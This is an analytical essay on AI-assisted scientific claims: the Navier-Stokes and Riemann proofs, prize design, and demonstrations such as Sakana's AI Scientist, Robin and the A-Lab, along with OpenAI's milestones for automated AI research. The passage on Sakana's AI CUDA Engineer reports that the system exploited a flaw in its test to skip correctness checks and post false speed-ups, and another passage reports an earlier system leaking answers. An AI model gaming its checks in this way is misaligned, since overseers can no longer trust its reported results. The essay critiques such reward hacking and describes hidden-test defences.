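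On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the fluid can break down with no outside force. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The proof answers the question the experts had in mind, and it should also meet the official description, since a force of zero is a smooth force. Anyone working only to the wording of the prize could have stopped in September with the weaker result.

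### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related equations for about a year when OpenAI started its work. They were extending a programme by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had studied how an outside force can make a fluid break down. In August, with help from several AI models, Buckmaster and Alpöge showed that a smooth force can cause such a breakdown in the Euler equations. OpenAI later concluded that the rumour it had heard was about them, although they had not solved a Millennium problem at that point.

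Buckmaster has publicly questioned whether OpenAI rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from the pair's work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that he also suggested that private material in Codex may have played a part. He says the pair put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and that almost nobody else he knew of was using a smooth force to attack the problem. He has said that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

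OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company thinks it unlikely, but "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also says it tried all four statements, which would explain how its agents came upon the smooth force without a tip. That explanation is plausible, but only the company can check it. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists the facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

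The two sides also disagree about their private talks in early September. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. He also says that when he said he would make their dealings public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat.

Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He has apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he withdrew it immediately. He also says Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him and said the company had offered to let the pair publish first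 and to suggest that they receive the prize.

The accounts of the authorship remark may be compatible. Both men describe an offer under which Buckmaster would write up OpenAI's proof, so Bubeck may have wanted to keep Alpöge off that paper, not off Buckmaster and Alpöge's own paper. It is harder to tell whether he was explaining a conflict of interest or pressing Buckmaster to drop a colleague. According to TNW, no independent process has tested either account.

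They also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge said the model had produced a proof "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, according to Bubeck, so the mathematics probably did come from the agents. However, people chose the problems, noticed which one looked promising, moved the agents to it and decided what to pass between groups. Under King's criteria for an AI scientist, some of those choices would count against the system's autonomy, but none of them matters under Clay's rules.

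Clay does consider who had already published the key ideas. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing on forced breakdown for years, whereas the pair's Euler result came out shortly before OpenAI's proof. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-enabled teams relied heavily on the earlier work, and that Fefferman regards Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as the heroes of the story. theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on the mathematics forum Mathstodon, imagined the prize going to those two because the institute cannot give it to an AI. That would stretch the rule, which allows an award to include earlier authors but doesn't say they can receive all of it.

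The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper presenting the proof names a company, OpenAI, as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. If the proof reaches Clay's committee, the institute will have to decide who solved the problem, or whether there is a solver it can reward.

### What a million dollars explains

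OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. According to Axios, its executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars". Daily Baltic gives an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity but does not name a source. The run probably cost more than the award on either figure, and at least ten times as much on the higher one.

The chance of failure makes the prize an even weaker incentive. A run that costs $10 million and has a one in five chance of success breaks even only if success is worth $50 million. The prize is $1 million, would be paid at least two years later and might be shared with someone else, so no company would pay for such a run just to win it.

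OpenAI says it published the result to report on the progress of its models. Altman said the effort began after the rumours about Anthropic's models, when "we were curious if ours could do it too". A company that sells AI models has an obvious commercial reason to find out, since customers, investors and possible recruits compare it with its rivals. How much this influenced OpenAI can only be inferred. OpenAI was also testing a new model, which can be worth paying for even if the attempt fails.

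Clay's list nevertheless affected what OpenAI did. OpenAI reports that its researchers gave their agents every open Millennium problem, so a different list would have led them to assign different problems. This is unusually direct evidence that a target influenced a developer's choice. The influence came from the list's fame and the clear wording of its problems, because the prize money was too small to matter and OpenAI did not want it.

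The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) gives three purposes for the institute's prizes: to show the public that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, to emphasise the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. None of these depends on the award covering a solver's costs. The announcement describes the Navier-Stokes problem as "apparently" settled and the process for awarding the prize as "deliberately unhurried".

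### The Riemann hypothesis and human understanding

On the day Alpöge released the second Navier–Stokes proof with Buckmaster, he also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem on Clay's list. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many prime numbers there are below a given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of that number.

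Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says that he began with an easier version of the question, then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Because a mathematician set the direction and Claude acted as a co-scientist, Clay has an identifiable person to consider for the prize, which it did not have with the Navier–Stokes run.

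The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a broader conjecture, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof of the original conjecture the next day. They could move so quickly because people don't have to follow a formal proof to know that it is valid. The computer checks the steps, and people have to confirm that the final theorem really is the Riemann hypothesis, with the right definitions and no hidden assumptions.

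Understanding the proof will take much longer. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Mathematicians will not read it that way, since much of any formal proof is routine detail, but somebody has to find the main ideas and explain them. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, calls the result perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics and compares it with Move 37, a 2016 AlphaGo move that astonished expert Go players, who also could see that it worked before they could explain why.

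TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) notes that Alpöge posted the code on his personal website and did not release a traditional paper. A personal website does not normally count as a qualifying publication under Clay's rules, so the two-year wait has probably not begun. The institute could relax its conditions if experts advise it to, but it would still require general acceptance among mathematicians. A quick computer check does not shorten the two years.

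The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects the journey from there to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It concedes that it wrote the rules when computers and formal verification were far less developed, but maintains that their principles remain valid because they concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

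When Clay set up the prizes, it had little need to separate proof from understanding. A mathematician who proved something so hard usually understood why it was true, and the referees had to understand it too before they could approve it. A correct proof was therefore a good proxy for new understanding. That proxy is now weaker, because AI systems can produce correct proofs that can be checked by computer but that nobody yet understands.

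Clay wants more than correct proofs, and its rules suit that larger aim better than they may appear to. There is still a reasonable case against making solvers wait. A proof in Lean is more certain to be correct than most refereed papers, so two more years of scrutiny would add almost nothing to confidence in its correctness, and other mathematicians can use the theorem immediately. The rules also give a developer with no interest in the money very little reason to explain its proofs.

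### Counting the problems that have fallen

A list of open problems can direct effort even without a prize. Developers can see which answers other people will notice, and outsiders can track progress. In December 2026, djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, published such a count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Using a ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them, djbinder found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

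The analysis also found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. These figures don't support the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements.

The jump is far too large to be a quirk of the ranking, but it measures something narrower than progress in mathematics as a whole. Counting mentions favours old problems with well-known names and problems in fields where people write many papers. Each entry also counts once, whether it is the Riemann hypothesis or something that matters to a few dozen specialists, and a single argument can settle several related entries. Alpöge's proof would count twice on any list with separate entries for the original and the generalised hypothesis.

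Developers also choose famous problems because they are famous. A high success rate on the top 100 could therefore reflect where companies used their computing power as well as what their systems can do, and it doesn't show how well the same systems would do on ordinary, unnamed problems. Failures are also harder to count than successes. In September, OpenAI's agents tried all the open Millennium problems, and the company announced a solution to one.

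### Contests that limit computing and secrecy

Other sponsors control how competitors reach an answer. In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets launched the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Half the money was for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Smaller prizes rewarded progress towards that standard. The ARC Prize is for programs that solve visual puzzles by working out a rule from a few examples. In 2025 its top award required a score of 85 per cent, and the best entry scored about 24 per cent.

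Governments set targets of this kind too. In November 2025 a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of computers, scientific data and AI tools. The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

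| Prize or programme | Verifier | Autonomy required | Resource caps | Disclosure | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prizes (2018 rules) | Referees, then the mathematical community, then a committee | None, and the winner must be a person | None | The published proof | None |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad, second progress prize (2024–25) | Exact match with hidden whole-number answers | Full during the scored run | A few hours on the contest's machines, without internet access | Winners publish their code and methods | Not part of the score |
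| ARC Prize (2025) | Exact match with hidden puzzle solutions | Full during the scored run | Up to 12 hours on the contest's machines, without internet access | Winners release their solutions as open source | Not part of the score |
| Genesis Mission (2025 order) | Demonstrations and reports by the Department of Energy | No fixed level | No cap on computing, which the government helps to supply | The department sets policies on data and ownership | Security rules for data, computers and users |

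OpenAI's run would have broken almost every limit in the two capped contests. Competitors get a few hours on a fixed set of machines, which is too little to run 10,000 agents, so they have to make small models work efficiently. The caps let a university team compete with a large company and make results easier to compare. However, because of the caps, a winning score does not show what the strongest systems can do.

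The disclosure rules deter some companies, because a developer that wants to keep its best model secret cannot win these contests and must show what the model can do some other way. For everyone else, much of the benefit comes from publication, because next year's competitors can start from this year's best entry. Clay requires a published proof, which lets mathematicians build on the result but doesn't help other developers build a system that could find one.

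A program in the two capped contests must work without human help once the scored run begins, but this is weak evidence that it could do research, because the organisers choose the problems and a computer can instantly check each answer against a known one. King would not call such a program an AI scientist, however well it scored.

ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, pays for work in advance. In early 2026 it backed 12 projects to build AI scientists, with about £500,000 each for nine months. The teams had to aim for systems that could propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and learn from the results, which is much closer to King's definition than solving puzzles. Grants suit goals like this, where nobody can specify the right answer beforehand. Teams are also paid even if their experiments fail, so they can try approaches that a contestant with one chance at a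 prize would avoid.

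## Flagship demonstrations

In a flagship demonstration, the developer decides what counts as success, often after seeing the results, whereas the sponsor of a prize decides in advance. People pick a problem, the system makes many attempts, and people choose which results to show. The developer then announces the best one under a short headline. This selection is not dishonest in itself, since human laboratories also publish their best work. But headlines rarely mention it, so readers can easily mistake the best of many attempts for a typical one.

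### One accepted paper out of three

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with several universities. In 2025 its researchers submitted three papers by a new version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) announced in *The AI Scientist-v2* that one of them was the first entirely AI-generated paper to pass peer review. Its review scores of 6, 7 and 6 put it above the workshop's acceptance threshold, while the other two papers fell short. The researchers withdrew the successful paper before publication, as arranged with the organisers, because the field had not yet agreed on rules for such work.

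The system wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote every word of the three papers. People gave it the workshop's theme, which was the limitations of deep learning and ideas that had not worked. They also changed the instructions to get more practical ideas, chose some real-world datasets and decided at each stage which outputs to keep. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the version published in Nature, give the numbers:

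| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Passed |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Fell short |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Fell short |

The three submissions therefore came from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. The 2025 report had described a pool of only about 40 ideas.

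UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), an announcement from one of the universities involved, said the system could do all this "without the assistance of humans". That fairly describes how the system wrote each paper, but not how three papers reached the workshop. Yamada and colleagues reply that without any filtering, the system would have produced the same papers and others, at a greater total cost.

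Sending all 37 write-ups would also have made more work for the reviewers. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including Sakana's three, and the total would have risen to 77. The system has an Automated Reviewer that could have filtered the write-ups, but it is lenient. It approved 52 per cent of a sample of papers from 2025 that the conference had rejected. In an earlier experiment with two human committees, the second committee approved only 17 per cent of the papers that the first had rejected.

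### Why a success needs its denominator

Suppose a developer submits three papers, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of passing. The chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so the developer can announce at least one success about 66 per cent of the time, even though its papers usually fail.

The workshop was also easier to get into than the main conference, accepting 70 per cent of submissions compared with 32 per cent. If three papers each had a 70 per cent chance, at least one would pass about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³). Passing was still a notable first for a machine-written paper, but one success in three attempts is too little evidence to estimate the system's pass rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent.

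Selection before submission makes the pass rate even harder to interpret. If each of the 37 write-ups had only a 3 per cent chance of being good enough, but people could always spot a good one, the chance of finding at least one good paper would be 1 − 0.97³⁷, or about 68 per cent. A system that succeeds 3 per cent of the time can produce the same headline as one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time, if people choose well from enough papers. The two failures show that Sakana's researchers could not choose perfectly, so the true effect of their filtering lies somewhere between no effect and that of perfect selection.

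Other projects have reported low success rates. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports about one successful idea for every ten generated. Human reviewers removed some, and others failed to beat the existing method. The paper also cites a project that counted 21 of its roughly 5,000 ideas as genuine innovations, or 0.4 per cent.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central register for all hypotheses that AI systems generate. If developers had to enter each hypothesis before testing it, outsiders could count the failures as well as the successes. A developer could still register thousands of vague hypotheses and claim whichever one came closest to the result, so each entry would need to state which results would count as a failure.

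Sakana's researchers wrote in their 2025 report that they wanted to see whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, "not what fraction of the time it can do so". They left the success rate for future work. This is evidence of how a demonstration can shape testing, because a team that needs one success has little reason to run enough trials to estimate a rate.

### What the workshop reviewers missed

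The successful paper tested a way of training a neural network to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as unseen arithmetic expressions, and reported that the method did not help. Sakana's researchers examined the code and found that about 57 per cent of the test examples also appeared in the training data.

This flaw affects the paper's main conclusion. A network can answer a repeated question from memory, so the test partly measured memory rather than the ability to handle new combinations. A method that improved that ability might have looked useless. The paper also credited the wrong people with inventing the type of network it used. Sakana's researchers judged the paper a borderline acceptance for a workshop and thought none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

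Neither of the two reviews Sakana published mentions the overlap. Both reviewers liked the topic and the honest negative result, and one reported low confidence in the evaluation. Peer reviewers mostly judge what a paper says and seldom have time to search its code for errors. Passing review is therefore weak evidence that a paper is correct, whether a human or a machine wrote it. But machines can produce plausible papers much faster, so their errors have more chances to get past reviewers.

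### Speed-ups from a broken test

In February 2025 Sakana announced another system, the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrites CUDA kernels (small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips) to make them faster. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the claim that it found kernels "with speedups as high as 10—100x" over standard versions. People chose the tasks and wrote the test that scored each kernel for correctness and speed. The system wrote many versions and kept improving those with the best scores.

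Outsiders who tried the kernels could not reproduce the speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The X user main_horse found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test. In some cases the flaw let a kernel skip the correctness check, so it could score highly for speed without doing the calculation properly. Sakana confirmed the problem and found further loopholes. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanked readers for testing the kernels, apologised, and said that it had tightened the test and was revising its paper and results.

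Selecting the best scores overrepresents such errors. Suppose a system writes 1,000 kernels. Of these, 990 are valid and run at most three times faster, while ten bypass the check and appear to run 50 times faster. Only 1 per cent of the kernels are faulty, but a developer who publishes the ten best results will publish only faulty ones, even without intending to deceive anyone.

Yamada and colleagues report that an earlier version of The AI Scientist also sometimes achieved deceptively good results in language modelling by leaking information about the words a model was supposed to predict. One remedy is to keep a second set of tests that the system never sees. If a program's score rises on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, the improvement is probably not real. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this method to thousands of attempts to optimise code, including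 graphics-chip kernels, with three leading models.

### The A-Lab's new materials

A faulty check can also spoil a demonstration whose developers report every attempt. In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab in Nature. This robotic laboratory mixes and heats powders, then uses X-rays to work out what it has made. The team reported making 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent.

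People chose the targets from computer predictions of stable materials. The laboratory's software then proposed recipes based partly on the published literature, and its robots carried them out. Software also interpreted the X-ray patterns to determine whether a sample contained enough of the target to count as a success. If the sample didn't, the system tried another recipe. King classifies the A-Lab as a self-driving laboratory.

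The chemists Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London re-examined the results with colleagues. In a 2024 paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged the automated reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable and found that the predictions often overlooked disorder, in which different elements can share the same positions in a crystal. The predicted compound looked new because each element had its own place, but the sample the lab made was often a known, disordered material.

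Ceder defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, while accepting that a person could analyse the samples more carefully. The chemists did not dispute that the robots had worked for 17 days. The mistake was in the count of successes, which depended on faulty analysis. Publishing the denominator of 58 made the claim look rigorous but could not correct that count.

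### Answers that were already in the literature

Some announced discoveries turn out to be correct but already known. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand problems, many of which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website.

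Bloom called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. He explained that marking a problem as open meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved it. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had found the solutions in the literature.

OpenAI's staff had chosen the list and had the model search for answers, which it did well. Finding an obscure proof, perhaps in another language or under different terminology, can save a mathematician months. But the claim that the answers were new was false, and nobody had emailed the person who maintained the list to check it.

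Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. Several agents built on Gemini 2.0 propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Scientists supply the question and test the best proposals in the laboratory. The best-known example came from José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London, who had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria but had not yet published the answer. The system proposed the same explanation within two days.

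New Scientist later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same team gave an important part of the answer. Penadés said everything had already been published, but in separate pieces that the system put together. The magazine also quoted an outside researcher, Steven O'Reilly, who objected that the drugs the system suggested for liver fibrosis were already well known to act against scarring.

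Combining scattered facts is a scientific skill that Kitano hoped machines would bring to biology. But a scientist's question and the background papers can reveal much of the answer. Judging how much the system contributed would require comparing it with experts who received the same papers but did not know the result.

Google's researchers published the system in Nature in May 2026. According to Nature's press release, new drug candidates and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, showed potential benefits in tests on cell lines. The researchers say the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. They present the system as an assistant to scientists.

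### Robin's drug candidate for blindness

Robin, a system built by FutureHouse, appeared in the same issue of Nature. FutureHouse had announced Robin's result a year earlier as its first AI-generated discovery. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) first reported in *Robin* that they had identified "a novel treatment" for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The treatment was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

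Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers, suggested ten mechanisms, and chose one: helping a layer of cells behind the retina swallow and clear debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested the top five, and a compound called Y-27632 worked. Robin suggested an experiment to find out why it worked and proposed a second list of drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and ripasudil had the strongest effect.

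People did all the laboratory work, and they used fluorescent beads instead of the retinal material Robin had recommended because beads were available. They also told the system what type of analysis to run, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that its data-analysis agent relied heavily on instructions written by experts. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) nevertheless called the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven" in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. Using beads instead of the recommended material is enough to make "entirely" too strong, although Robin did propose the mechanism, the drugs and the follow-up experiment.

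Robin's estimate of the effect fell between versions of the paper. In the 2025 preprint, Robin estimated that ripasudil raised the cells' uptake to 7.5 times that of untreated cells, while a human analysis of the same experiment put it at 1.75 times. The researchers gave the larger figure in the main sentence and the smaller one in brackets. In the Nature version, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, Robin's figure is 1.89 times, close to the human one.

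Part of such a difference can come from judgement, because experts disagree about which readings come from living single cells and which come from debris. Robin can run ten separate analyses and look for a consensus, which protects against one odd choice but not against a mistake that all ten share.

The claim also became more limited. The Nature abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to therapeutic candidates and "in vitro efficacy", meaning an effect in cells outside the body. It adds a second compound, KL001, which affects the cells' daily rhythm. The study tested neither compound in patients with the disease.

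Testing 15 drugs also raises the chance that one of them appears to work by luck. A new experiment on the best-performing drug guards against this. FutureHouse later reported further validation in human retinal cells that more closely resemble those in the eye. This makes a lucky result less likely, although replication by an independent laboratory would be stronger evidence.

Outsiders mostly questioned whether the idea was new. They pointed to earlier proposals to use the same class of drugs against macular degeneration, Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. Ghareeb and colleagues had themselves noted earlier suggestions to use such drugs for the wet form of the disease, and a paper showing that Y-27632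 helped retinal cells clear debris.

FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form. Its head of science, Andrew White, welcomed comments that the idea was obvious in retrospect, since they meant that people found it believable. The team also accepted that the idea was not comparable to AlphaGo's "move 37". Both sides can be right, because an expert may find a hypothesis sensible without ever having thought of it. Robin's contribution is useful if it leads someone to test a drug that would otherwise have gone untested.

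The team took two and a half months to go from the concept of Robin to a submitted paper. A clinical trial would take far longer and might show that the drug does nothing for patients. A cell experiment is enough to demonstrate a laboratory's system, but most of the work of developing a treatment comes after it. FutureHouse may want both a demonstration and a treatment, but it made its first announcement when only the demonstration was complete.

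### Who did the work at Chalmers

In September 2026 Chalmers announced that an AI scientist "autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries". The system is an updated version of Eve, King's robot scientist, with language models and automated reasoning added. Researchers gave it information about yeast, including its genome, its metabolism and the results of earlier studies. According to Wik (2026), the system identified promising questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and revised its understanding.

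The text below the headline is more restrained. It refers to "minimal human intervention", and King says people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. The journal article is titled *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, with a subtitle about laboratory validation. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026) kept the stronger message, reporting that the system could carry out the full scientific process with minimal human input.

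Wik's announcement does not name a particular discovery, give the number of hypotheses the system tested, or mention outside replication, so readers cannot tell how important the discoveries are or how often the system was right. King's own criteria call for a full log of human interventions, which would show what "minimal" means here.

Developers apply the word "autonomous" to quite different divisions of labour:

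| Demonstration | What people did | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Set the theme, chose some data, filtered ideas, experiments and papers | Proposed ideas, ran computer experiments, wrote the papers |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Chose the tasks and wrote the test | Wrote and improved the kernels |
| A-Lab | Chose the target materials and built the analysis tools | Selected recipes, made samples and interpreted them |
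| GPT-5 on Erdős problems | Chose the list and announced the results | Searched the literature |
| Google's co-scientist | Posed the questions and ran the experiments | Proposed and ranked hypotheses |
| Robin | Named the disease, ran the experiments, directed the analysis, wrote the paper | Proposed the mechanism and drugs, analysed the data |
| Chalmers yeast laboratory | Chose yeast, supplied the knowledge, set priorities | Proposed questions and experiments, evaluated results |

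In every case, people defined the broad problem. Bisht and colleagues make the same point about several prominent systems, including Robin, and add that people supplied the data and decided what would count as success. They therefore regard current systems in the natural sciences as co-scientists. They do not extend the argument to mathematics, where proof checkers make verification fast.

A person's choice of problem can decide whether a demonstration succeeds, even if the person typed only one line and the system read hundreds of papers. Robin's developers picked a disease for which cheap cell tests and approved drugs were available. Sakana's researchers picked a workshop that welcomed negative results, which suited a system whose ideas often failed. Both choices were reasonable, but they made success more likely, and a system that chose its own problems would not have had that help.

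### The case for demonstrations

A demonstration can show that something is possible at all, which an average cannot. If sceptics hold that no machine can write a paper that passes peer review, one such paper proves them wrong, however many others failed. Picking one success from many attempts does not weaken this kind of claim, as long as the result is sound. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would be just as valid if its agents had made a million failed attempts first.

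An early success can also show where a technology is heading. Yamada and colleagues argue that once a machine-learning method begins to work, even with obvious flaws, it often improves rapidly within a few years. They found that papers from The AI Scientist scored higher when it used newer models, although the scores came from their own Automated Reviewer. Events in mathematics support their argument. Weil's claim about open Erdős problems was false in October 2025, but within a year AI systems were solving far more famous problems, so his mistake was not proof that the models could not do original mathematics.

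Some demonstrations have also passed further checks. A human analysis confirmed that Robin's first compound worked, and later experiments supported ripasudil. Laboratory tests supported some of the co-scientist's suggestions for leukaemia. Because the developers were involved in these tests, the results are weaker evidence than independent replications, but stronger evidence than a press release.

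Public claims attract people who want to test them. Users exposed the faulty CUDA kernels within days because Sakana had published the code, and Bloom corrected the Erdős claim almost as quickly. Schoop, Palgrave and their colleagues could dispute the A-Lab's results because its team had released the X-ray data. If these developers had kept their results private, they might have gone on believing them. Sakana also disclosed the overlap in its paper's test data and how many outputs it had discarded. Most human authors reveal less about their failed drafts.

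This defence is strongest where claims are easy to check. Anyone with a suitable graphics chip could run Sakana's kernels in an evening, and Bloom only had to look at the references. But testing whether ripasudil slows blindness requires patients, money and years. An exaggerated claim about a drug can therefore go uncorrected for much longer than one about a program, even if both developers are equally open.

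Clinical Laboratory International reports that Robin's components are openly available, while Google is giving selected research groups access to its co-scientist. Outsiders can therefore run Robin on a disease of their choice and count how often its suggestions fail, but they need Google's approval to do the same with the co-scientist.

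## Dated milestones for automating AI research

Developers choose when to publish demonstrations, so outsiders don't hear about the ones that never worked, but they can check whether a developer meets a date it announced in advance. In October 2025 OpenAI set two dates for automating AI research: a research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company said it had reached the first goal.

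### Why AI research became the challenge

Both dates are steps towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The Information describes an automated AI researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Unlike a discovery about yeast, a better way to train models can make the next AI system a better researcher. AI research is also convenient to automate because most of its experiments run on computers and need no robots or laboratory samples.

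In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He doubts that greatly speeding up the field is the right choice for researchers as a group, though he hopes automated research will help make AI safe.

Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it tried harder, but the company puts self-improvement and automated safety research first because he considers them more urgent. This is direct evidence that the goal of automating AI research affects what OpenAI works on, but not that the dates do, since he would presumably feel the same urgency without them.

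A dated goal also let OpenAI avoid an argument over the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which companies have long said they are working towards without agreeing on a definition. In TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Sam Altman says he would rather build a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspects that self-improvement is OpenAI's "new AGI". Although the date is easy to check, "researcher" can be as vague as "general intelligence" until somebody defines it.

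### How the intern differs from the researcher

Altman presented the two dates as forecasts as well as goals. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also called these objectives the "core thrust" of the company's research programme.

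Pachocki's roadmap distinguished the two milestones by how much of the work a system could do alone. The Decoder reported that the intern would significantly speed up research by people, while the researcher would run independent projects. OpenAI has since described the intern's work as tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. A research project usually takes months, so the milestones differ largely in how long a system can work before somebody has to redirect it.

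Past trends give a rough idea of whether 18 months is enough to cover that distance. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Eighteen months at the faster rate is 4.5 doublings, which would turn three working days into about 68, or a little over three months. The slower rate would give only about 18 days. OpenAI's second date is reasonable if the recent trend continues and also holds for research, but looks too early if progress returns to its former pace.

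Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, also describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. That requires judgement about what is worth studying, as well as the ability to work for long periods. An agent could work for three months without that judgement if somebody else chose the problem and specified it in detail.

The description of the second milestone has also changed. In 2025, The Decoder described a "fully autonomous" researcher, while OpenAI now says it wants one "that can work under human supervision". The two may be compatible, since a supervisor can leave a project alone for weeks, but a system that needs a person's approval every week would fit the newer description and arguably not the older one. The newer goal is both easier to meet and safer, so it's unclear from the change which of these mattered to OpenAI.

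### OpenAI's evidence for the intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks when people direct it, even if some of them would take a person a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. The intern is therefore a co-scientist. The company gives several measures of how its research staff use coding agents:

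| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Running time | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026 |
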